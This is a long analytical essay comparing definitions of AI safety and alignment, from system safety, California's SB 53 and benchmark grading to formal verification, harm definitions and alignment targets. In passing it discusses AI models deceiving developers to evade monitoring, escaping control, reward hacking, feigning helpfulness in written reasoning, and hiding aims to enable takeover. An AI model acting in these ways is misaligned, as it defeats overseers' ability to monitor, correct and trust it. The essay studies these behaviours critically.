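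A narrow definition would also exclude good work for bad reasons. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on an existing model, and only one claims that its results will carry over to far more capable systems. Under the narrow definition, only that team is doing safety research. But its claim is separate from the experiment and may be false, and the people most likely to make it are those who already believe that future catastrophes are what matters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of the harm they do now.

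They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. A field limited to engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are, would leave out theoretical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. They also believe that harm from AI agents pursuing their own goals has no real counterpart in traditional safety engineering, so a field limited to its methods might miss it.

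Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field open to every harm would not have to neglect catastrophes, which would lose only their automatic priority. Work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't.

This reply depends on how Harding and Kirk-Giannini set up the comparison. They imagine a broad field whose members choose projects solely by how much harm the work is likely to prevent. Such a field would prevent more harm than one with an extra restriction, so the setup almost guarantees that the broad definition does better. Careers and deadlines also influence what real funders and researchers choose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. They count this in favour of the broad definition, but it could also draw researchers towards problems that are easy to measure and away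 from worse ones. A narrow definition might then help by reserving money for work that would otherwise be neglected. Their stronger argument is that smaller harms and catastrophes have overlapping causes, which gives even someone who cares only about catastrophe a reason to study smaller harms.

The Safety Conception is also an incomplete guide to which harms count. It excludes questions about who has power over AI and whether they hold it legitimately, unless the aim of asking them is to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work in their field mostly takes for granted which outcomes are harmful and that people can measure them. So a developer who agrees that all harm counts still needs a list of harms, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

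### Whether a model can be safe

The pharmacist made the dosing helper a hundred times safer without changing the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that safety always belongs to a whole system, including the software, the people who operate it, their instructions and their surroundings. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, a discipline that the engineer Nancy Leveson did much to develop. A component such as a model can be reliable, meaning roughly that it consistently does what it is supposed to do, but Dobbe denies that it can be safe by itself.

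Dobbe supports this by arguing that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition software can help somebody persecute a minority precisely because it identifies people almost perfectly. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. He thinks the *International AI Safety Report* confuses reliability with safety when it discusses how dependably models avoid unsafe outputs. He also objects that its glossary defines a system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, leaving out the people.

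A general-purpose model has no single set of users, tasks and surroundings, so Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He is also concerned that, because software is so flexible, companies tend to fix a problem by adding another layer instead of redesigning the system. His other practical concern is that the company that trains a general model is usually far removed from the people who understand the hospital ward or cockpit where it will be used.

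Safety clearly depends on context. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, likewise asks what it means for the *use* of AI to be safe. But "oxymoron" is too strong. Some properties of a model raise the risk in nearly every setting where people use it. If Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, every company that relies on reading that reasoning has a weaker safeguard. People also make meaningful safety claims about other general-purpose products. A manufacturer can call a power socket safe for ordinary household use without knowing what anyone will plug into it, though a hospital may still need a different one for an operating theatre. Dobbe is more cautious, answering "In some ways, yes" to his own question of whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe.

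A weaker version of his view would require every safety claim to name an operating context, even a broad one. That would still take a lot of work. The hospital would have to assess its dosing helper separately from the model inside it, and reassess it after changing the staff's instructions. A developer with hundreds of millions of users couldn't list all their uses, let alone test them. Dobbe recommends simpler, purpose-built systems for many settings where lives are at stake. These would be easier to assess, but if a simpler system gave worse advice, its mistakes could harm patients more than the better assessment helped them.

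### Yudkowsky's even odds

Some definitions avoid part of this argument by setting a numerical limit on risk. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an extremely low bar for a powerful AI, which was that it have less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also required the system to be useful enough to end the period in which somebody else might build a deadly one, which excludes harmless devices such as pocket calculators.

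Yudkowsky was not recommending those odds. He thought a sufficiently powerful AI built with existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so most of the difficulty lay in getting the risk below near certainty. Developers who reached even odds would presumably understand enough to improve them a great deal, though the remaining danger might come from something they didn't understand at all.

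Taken literally as a limit on acceptable risk, Yudkowsky's bar would allow a system that had nearly a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people alive and otherwise killed up to a billion, so the expected deaths could approach 4.5 billion. The dosing helper would satisfy the limit on deaths even if it killed every patient in the country. Nobody could check the probability by counting outcomes, because deaths on that scale can happen only a few times at most. People would have to estimate it by judgement, and two well-informed people might put the same system at 5% and 95%. The bar helps explain how bad Yudkowsky believes the situation is, but a company that called its product "safe" in this sense would badly mislead its customers.

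### The catastrophe threshold in California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes a number that companies must work with. According to the law firm Goodwin's article *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed the act on September 29, 2025, and it was to take effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Wang compared SB 1047, which mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial damage, with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which addresses everyday harms such as discrimination. Because the two focus on different harms, a model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

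SB 53 keeps this focus. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of the following in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

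This definition puts a number on the severity of harm but not on its probability. Lawyers could argue about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths is "material". The law also doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish how they apply them, and comply with what they have published. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the approach as "very light-touch" and based on transparency. The approach spares small companies and leaves technical judgements to people who know the models, but it also lets the company taking the risk largely decide how much is acceptable.

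The words "single incident" exclude more harm than the number 50 does. If the dosing helper killed one patient a day, it would kill 365 people in a year without meeting the definition, because each death would be a separate incident. Even a single error that killed 60 patients would probably not meet it, since a mistaken dose isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. A chatbot that slowly made a million people more anxious wouldn't count either. Other laws may cover these harms, but a company can truthfully report finding no catastrophic risk under SB 53 while its product is unsafe by the engineering definition.

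The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report some events before a catastrophe happens. One such event is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report this to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, even if nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, but the law doesn't require it to review the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

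### Grades relative to other systems

*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades AI systems largely by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. Its prompts are designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answers in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Systems receive one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

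This helps a buyer choose between two chatbots, and it avoids a long argument about an acceptable rate. But such a grade can't establish that a system is safe by the engineering definition, because the reference system may itself be unsafe. Suppose a good grade required at most half as many unsafe answers as the reference system, and the reference failed on 2 prompts in 100. A system that failed on 1 in 100 would earn the grade. That is a hundred times the error rate that was unacceptable in the dosing helper, though prompts written to cause trouble produce more failures than ordinary questions do.

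A relative grade can also change even if the system stays the same. If MLCommons replaced the reference in this example with one that failed on only 2 prompts in 1,000, the same chatbot would lose its good grade. Raising the standard keeps pressure on developers as the technology improves, but nobody could compare grades from before and after the change.

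## Safe as proof against a written specification

AILuminate's grades are based on samples of a system's answers, so they don't show how the system would respond to untested prompts. Some researchers require stronger evidence before they would call a system safe. They want a proof that it satisfies a written specification, or a stated limit on the probability that it fails to. In 2024, a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI".

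A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, a proof that other people can check, showing that the system satisfies the specification as long as the world behaves like the model.

For the drug-dosing helper, the world model might be a set of equations for how quickly a drug enters and leaves the blood, given a patient's weight and kidney function. The specification might require the probability of a toxic concentration within 24 hours to stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the helper's dosing rule meets this limit for every patient the equations cover. A hospital could then check the certificate without trusting the developer or understanding how the helper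 chooses its doses. The hospital would still have to decide whether one in a million is an acceptable risk.

Tests can also support a limit on the probability of failure. If the helper gets 3,000 randomly chosen cases right, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000, because a helper with that failure rate would get all 3,000 right only about 5% of the time. But a limit of one in a million would require about three million cases without a failure, and it would hold only if future patients resembled the ones in the test. A proof covers every case in the world model, including those no tester would think of.

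A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is a good one. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls the first task verification ("did I build the system right?"). It distinguishes this from validation ("did I build the right system?"), which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society.

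### Writing down "harm"

A toxic concentration is easy to specify in milligrams per litre, but it is only a proxy for what the hospital cares about, which is whether the helper harms its patients. Harm is much harder to define. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action with a chosen default action. Let U measure how well off the patient is. If the system took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

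h = E[max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}],

where ā is the default action and y* is the outcome it would have had. The E stands for an average over the possible values of y*, given what actually happened, because nobody can be sure what the default would have led to. If the default would have been worse, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit.

One of their examples shows why this definition needs a causal model. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a system that compared only survival rates would rank them equally. But if treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not, half of those it kills would have recovered without it. With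 no treatment as the default, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths per patient, and treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero.

Survival rates alone can't reveal this difference, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a system that maximises any score based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment, even if its developers retrain it in the new environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has lower expected harm and at least as much expected utility. A specification about harm therefore seems to require a world model that covers causes as well as statistics.

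Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up below the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

This definition of harm uses "caused" in a broader sense than "it would not have happened otherwise". The test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different under the alternative action, with some of the other facts held as they actually were. The harm is strict if, with nothing held fixed, the alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

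Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 1, and a patient would end up at 0.2 with no treatment, 0.6 with drug A and 0.9 with drug B. The dosing helper chooses drug A.

| Definition | What somebody has to choose | Working | Did the helper harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Default action: no treatment | max{0, 0.2 − 0.6} = 0 | No |
| Counterfactual | Default action: drug B | max{0, 0.9 − 0.6} = 0.3 | Yes, by 0.3 |
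| Causal | Default level: 0.2 | 0.6 is not below 0.2 | No |
| Causal | Default level: 0.9, with drug B among the options | 0.6 is below 0.9, and drug B would have given 0.9 | Yes, strictly |
| Causal | Default level: 0.9, without drug B among the options | No option gives more than 0.6 | No |

Both definitions can give either answer, depending on what the patient could reasonably expect, which neither definition specifies. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, with one who leaves none in a European country where nobody expects it. The two cases have the same causal structure, but only the American waiter has a plausible complaint.

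Both groups of researchers consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets people see exactly what they disagree about. But a developer could also exploit it to pass. If the default action is no treatment, the helper could give every patient drug A and satisfy a specification of zero harm, even in a hospital with plenty of drug B.

### Where the two definitions disagree

The definitions give different results when one threat prevents another. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car carrying a passenger, Bob, detects a stationary car on the road ahead. Bob would need ten seconds to take control, but the cars would collide in eight. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the crash would have.

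No injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. If the default action is to do nothing, the counterfactual harm is zero, because Bob would have been worse off under that default. The causal definition, with a default level of 1, implies that his car did harm him. It lets us hold fixed the fact that he didn't hit the stationary car while imagining that his car never steered into the fence, and in that case he is unhurt. The harm isn't strict, because without the swerve he would have crashed. Bob may reply that his car should have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. The alert adds a third option to the model, and if he would indeed have avoided the obstacle, the harm becomes strict.

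Richens and colleagues think this way of identifying causes implies harm where there is none. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer didn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if one holds fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by the causal definition, the officer harmed him.

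The counterfactual definition also has an awkward case, in which a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is the one in the guidelines. The doctor took that action, so the harm is zero under the definition. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default here, which gives the intuitive answer that the treatment harmed the patient. In another of their cases, where a doctor neglects to treat a patient at all, they use the treatment in the guidelines as the default. These choices are sensible, but people make them by judging which comparison suits each case. A verifier can't do that, so somebody has to write a rule for choosing the default in advance, and neither paper provides one.

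The definitions are more useful when the system is narrow and the comparison is obvious. Richens and colleagues applied theirs to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose lower than the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that narrows the list of answers from which a human expert chooses. Harm here means, roughly, that the expert makes a mistake with the software that she would not have made alone. The user sets a numerical limit on the average harm, which is a small example of a written specification, and the method looks for settings that stay below it. Under certain assumptions, people can estimate or at least bound this harm from ordinary records.

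### What the complexity results rule out

Even with a perfect specification, the verifier has to find a proof. Computer scientists have shown that this can be extremely slow and that no method can succeed for every possible system.

The argument for the second claim starts with a hypothetical checker that can always tell correctly whether any given AI system will ever do harm. For any computer program P, we could build a system that runs P harmlessly and then does something harmful if P finishes. The checker's answer for that system would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question correctly for every P, so the checker can't exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Watching the system while it runs doesn't avoid the problem. Großmann cites a 2021 result by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive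 systems, whether an action will cause harm is also undecidable at runtime.

This argument applies to systems that can run any program with unlimited memory. A feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of steps, always finishes, so a checker could in principle work out the answer, but it might take too long. Many of these networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods can skip most of the combinations for some networks. But in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large group of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

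Recent papers extend these results to alignment and safety. According to Großmann, Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property for all its inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited. Großmann reports a still worse result for an idealised kind of transformer, where checking simple properties may take exponentially growing memory.

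Yao claims in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that verifying safety is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because one harmful output is enough to show that a system is unsafe, while showing that it is safe requires ruling out harm for every input. Yao assumes that the system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means no catastrophic harm for any input.

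These theorems don't prevent a developer from proving that a particular system is safe, because they concern the worst case for methods that must work on every system of a given kind. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably", which means without mistakes, for every safe system and in a reasonable time. A developer who gives up completeness can still have the other two. The verifier may then answer "don't know", and the developer releases only the systems that the verifier certifies. The developer will reject some safe systems, and engineers may have to redesign a system to make the proof easier.

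Katz and colleagues did something similar in the paper that proved their NP-completeness result. They checked networks with 300 on-off units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, among other properties, that a network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Language models are enormously larger, and nobody can state what they should do in such simple terms, so this success is weak evidence that developers could do the same for a chatbot. But it does refute Yao's claim that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineers' sense.

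Yao's argument for that claim is called the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. To make the result safe, they would need examples that cover every rule, and to produce those they would need the list. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. But the claim that safety requires this list is doubtful. The drone engineers could check the right-turn rule without first listing every situation in the air because the rule was much simpler than the behaviour they had trained the network to produce.

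Yao also writes that verification remains hard when one allows some error, which would matter a great deal if "some error" meant that a system may fail on a few inputs. But the paper uses ε both for the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely and for how far an input may vary while the system stays safe. A larger ε in the second sense makes the requirement stricter, and a proof that this stricter requirement is hard to verify wouldn't show that it is hard to keep failures rare. Yao says that a formal check of the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, was still in progress when the paper appeared.

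The definition of harm can make verification harder. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general under their definition. They expect this to matter little in practice, because the models people use for such questions should have few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that this rules out many machine-learning models, including their own model of aripiprazole, in which the dose can take any value in a range.

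### When the world model is wrong

A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Suppose the dosing helper's world model assumes that kidneys clear the drug at a normal rate. The verifier could then produce a valid proof of safety for a helper that poisons patients with kidney failure. This is probably the most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI, and faster computers or better mathematics wouldn't answer it, because the proof contains no mistake.

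Whose model the verifier uses also matters. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm as the chance, estimated from an AI system's own internal model, that its decision would spoil an outcome that had turned out well under a baseline decision. This definition may help people predict what a system will do. But if it were used as a safety specification, a system whose model was wrong about kidneys could pass even if its decisions damaged them.

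Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that their proofs are relative to a model, but reply that every safety claim depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets a kidney specialist check those assumptions for mistakes. Someone who relies on test results also assumes that future patients will resemble the ones in the tests, usually without writing this down. The model doesn't have to be exact, because modelers can allow for a wide range of clearance rates and require the proof to hold for all of them. While the system is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with measured blood levels and, if they differ too much, switch to a simpler procedure such as calling a doctor.

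This is a good reply for the dosing helper, because the relevant science is old, the measurements are quick, and a cautious model would mostly lead to cautious doses. It probably works for electricity grids too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had grids in mind as one use for Safeguarded AI, a research programme along these lines that Dalrymple set up.

This approach is much less convincing for a general chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people believe and do after reading its answers. Nobody has equations for those effects. A model that allowed for every plausible reaction would include so many possible outcomes that hardly any answer could be proved safe, and a monitor might not detect a slow change in people's beliefs until long after it began.

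Some harms also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In a thought experiment from Großmann, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind to each other, which is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful for making a weapon. Even if the company had checked every line of the proof and consulted every available expert, the pathogen would still have been missing from the model.

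## Aligned with what: instructions, intentions, interests or outcomes

A claim of alignment is relative to a target, meaning whatever the system ought to follow, just as a proof of safety is relative to a specification. Researchers use "aligned" for many different targets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, under which an AI system's goals, values and behaviour should be consistent with what its creators or operators intended. But scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research uses a shorter working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This is easier to test, as long as someone has defined "intended". The choice of target matters because people give instructions they don't mean, want things that are bad for them, and sometimes intend to hurt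 others.

### One request and six targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets, mostly by considering one person who gives a task to one AI system. Suppose that Sam, a 40-year-old office worker, tells a travel assistant, "Get me home for Christmas as cheaply as possible." The assistant can read his messages and past bookings, and it has some other information:

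- The cheapest airport has no bus service over Christmas, which Sam doesn't know.
- Sam's doctor has told him not to fly so soon after lung surgery, but he understands the risk and wants to fly anyway.
- He has added the airline's drinks package to nearly every past booking, although he often says he wants to drink less.
- The booking sites offer a student discount and don't check who is a student.

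| Target | The assistant does | What this means for Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Sam tells it to do | A 31-hour route that lands at 11:40 p.m. on Christmas Day |
| Expressed intentions | What Sam means | A cheap flight that lands in time for Christmas dinner |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | The same flight with the drinks package |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | A flight to an airport with a bus |
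| Interests | What is best for him, objectively speaking | A train, with the student discount |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as Sam or his society defines it | An adult ticket, perhaps for the flight |

Gabriel finds a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI systems shouldn't follow instructions in an extremely literal way. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. In the racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score circled to collect points and never finished the race.

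Following Sam's intentions takes much more knowledge, including when his family eats. Even if a system understood him perfectly, if it worked much faster than people do, it would have to make choices that nobody had yet formed an intention about. Intentions can also be mistaken or malicious. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes calling a system "aimable" if it does what its creator or user intends, good or bad. The chatbot that wrote fraudulent letters to pensioners was aimable in this sense. The post proposes "goalcraft" for the separate job of choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes.

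Behaviour is easier to record than intention, and developers already rely on it heavily. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of systems that offer users whatever their clicks suggest they want. But the same behaviour fits many different preferences. Sam may buy the drinks package because he likes drinking, because he is afraid of flying, or because the website ticks the box for him. His recorded behaviour also includes little from emergencies, which are rare but matter a great deal. Gabriel's deeper objection is that it's unclear why preferences revealed by behaviour should have any authority. Some people are addicted to things that harm them, and some want to control other people's private lives. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have always been deprived may learn to want very little. A system that satisfied their preferences would help keep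 them deprived.

Asking what Sam would want if he knew about the bus corrects an obvious mistake, but somebody then has to work out what a better-informed Sam would choose, and nobody can settle that from records of the real Sam. Good information also doesn't guarantee good aims. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a perfectly rational and informed person can still want to harm himself or others. Some philosophers reply that it is also irrational to pursue worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but Gabriel considers this too disputed to be a practical target.

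People disagree less about interests. Most accept that health, security, education and relationships are part of a good life, so an assistant aligned with Sam's interests would try to keep him off the plane. In doing so, it would overrule him about a risk he understands. Autonomy is also on most lists of what is good for people, so a sensible version would count that loss too. Another weakness is that people's interests can include things they aren't entitled to. Saving money with the student discount is in Sam's interest, just as stealing may be in a thief's.

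This is largely why Gabriel prefers values, in the form of moral principles that combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm somebody else. An assistant that followed it would probably warn Sam, book his flight and refuse to claim the discount. One that followed a principle of protecting life first might refuse to book the flight. So "aligned with values" doesn't determine what the assistant should do until somebody chooses the principles. Gabriel and his colleague Geoff Keeling have since proposed choosing them by a fair process, but Großmann thinks this moves the problem to defining "fair".

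*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to measure. The paper instead defines them as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria. For example, honesty is one of Sam's values if he once bought a ticket because he wanted to be honest, even though the barrier was open, but aisle seats aren't if he picks them to get off the plane sooner. This definition is an improvement, though it relies on people to report their motives accurately.

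Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", the belief that developers can first build a system able to follow any target and then choose the target. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise total happiness. Rights are harder to teach this way, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do. This argument is probably weaker now than when Gabriel made it in 2020, since developers also train language models on feedback generated from written principles, which can mention rights. But a model that scores well on average may still break a rule that should have no exceptions.

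### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, so an aligned AI can still be wrong about what that is. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges, and he still counts the AI as aligned.

The sentence "it is trying to do what she wants" has two readings. On the *de re* reading (about the thing), the AI is trying to get the particular thing she wants, oranges. This is false, because the AI is trying to get apples. On the *de dicto* reading (about what is said), the AI is trying to do whatever she wants, under that description, and this is true. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading. He compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing his best. If the assistant learns more about his employer's tastes, he becomes a better assistant, but he was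 already trying to help her.

The definition separates motive from ability. Under it, an AI that wants to kill everyone but is too weak to try is misaligned, while a well-meaning AI that makes a moral mistake is still aligned. Christiano thought the problem of motive was more urgent than the problem of ability and would need different methods. This is plausible, since a system that is trying to help has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

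Christiano accepts that an AI aligned by his definition could in principle kill everyone through a well-meaning mistake. Readers objected that the definition also moves urgent problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they sound less important. These problems include helping people work out what they value and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano later agreed that a definition shouldn't settle which research comes first, but he still wanted a word for the problem of motive alone. That seems reasonable, provided that companies using the word tell their customers how much it excludes.

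It's also unclear how badly a system can misunderstand its operator and still be "trying to do what she wants". If its designers gave it a fixed but wrong formula for human wishes, it might pursue that formula and ignore everything she said. Christiano gives no exact boundary, but he expects an aligned AI to try to clarify what its operator wants when the decision matters enough to justify bothering her. This suggests a partial test. If she tells the AI that she prefers oranges and it keeps buying her apples, it's hard to believe that it merely misunderstood her.

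Nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a machine, which is a further difficulty. Christiano warns against assuming that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for having many surviving descendants, but few people try to have as many as possible.

*ConflictBench* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between humans and AI systems, tries to score motive separately from ability. Its grading instructions describe it as a test of "heart/intent", not "brain/capability". The grader reads the model's written reasoning along with its actions. A model that consistently puts protecting people first counts as aligned even if it fails because it can't work out how, but a capable, self-interested model does not. Signs of misalignment include planning to pretend to help and struggling to choose between a human life and the model's own task.

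These instructions make the definition usable but depart from it. The grader should record a failure if the model's final action directly causes the bad outcome, but under Christiano's definition, a well-meaning model could cause that outcome by mistake and still be aligned. The scores also depend on how accurately the written reasoning reflects the model's motives, so a model that had learned to write kind thoughts could pass without having kind motives.

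### Judging by results

Some researchers define alignment by what a system does rather than by its motives. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls an agent "impact aligned" if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. An AI that buys apples for its operator, unaware that the operator is severely allergic to them, would probably fail this test, however good its motives. An AI that wants to kill people but is too weak to act would pass, at least until it became stronger. An impact-based definition therefore suits people who want protection from honest mistakes, but those who want a warning before anything goes wrong have good reason to prefer one based on motive.

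Under the broadest outcome definition, an AI is aligned if running it leads to good long-term results. Christiano objected that this makes nearly everything relevant to human survival part of alignment. Fundamental physics, for example, would become alignment research, because an AI might destroy the world in a physics experiment whose dangers nobody understood.

Großmann objects that people can't falsify a claim of misalignment if the bad result is their only evidence for it. For example, if a company says its assistant failed Sam because it was misaligned, and the only sign of misalignment is that failure, no observation could count against the explanation.

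The word "intention" makes it easy to change the target after seeing the result. Großmann points out that it can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If Sam's assistant books the 31-hour route and he misses dinner, a reviewer can say it ignored his goal. If it books a more expensive flight and he can't pay his rent, the same reviewer can say it ignored his instruction. Großmann therefore wants testers to choose the target in advance.

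He is right about intentions that people reconstruct afterwards. But this doesn't rule out every outcome definition, because people can also fix an outcome in advance, such as "No more than one missed connection per thousand bookings this winter", which anyone can check. The definition of impact alignment would be much clearer if it specified when "we" make the judgement and with what information. The AI in Großmann's example, which invents the Transformer in 2000, passes if we use only what people knew then, but it may fail if we use everything that happened later.

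A target fixed in advance will also leave things out, because nobody can list everything an assistant mustn't do. According to Großmann, recent definitions from OpenAI and METR count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misaligned whether or not it causes harm. These definitions work well for the attack on Hugging Face, which one of the agents recognised as out of scope, but less well where nobody has stated the scope.

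In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith suggests asking what users or designers would have strongly rejected after a little reflection. Suppose a company's written rules for its model imply that the model should lie about its own safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, and the people who wrote the rules never considered this case. It is then unclear what they intended. If the rules accidentally implied that the model should kill everyone, that would clearly be unintended. Carlsmith thinks that preventing the clear cases is often enough. His test reconstructs intentions afterwards, which Großmann warns against, but it is less open to abuse if people apply it only to behaviour that the designers would obviously have rejected.

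Results can also reveal faults that a check against intentions would miss. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues of software that assigns police patrols. When more patrols go to an area, officers observe more crime there, which leads the software to send still more patrols. The study found that this process can run out of control even when officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Each assignment might still be what the police department intended. Bad results are weak evidence of misalignment but a good reason to investigate.

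### Three ideals that can conflict

The disagreement goes beyond motives and results, because researchers also have different dangers in mind. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals that go by the name "AI alignment":

- **Task reliability:** an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible.
- **Social judiciousness:** an AI is misaligned if its outputs, where people actually use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society.
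- **Takeover avoidance:** an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is that a system more capable than people would hide such an aim until nobody could stop it.

A wrong sum and the bag of apples are both small misalignments by the standard of task reliability. Christiano would call both errors by a system that may be perfectly aligned. The EU AI Act's phrase "alignment with human intent" fits task reliability best, and on that reading the recommender that addicts its audience could comply. Jha and colleagues want researchers to explain these differences to lawmakers, who otherwise can't tell which kind of evidence is relevant to the harm they are worried about.

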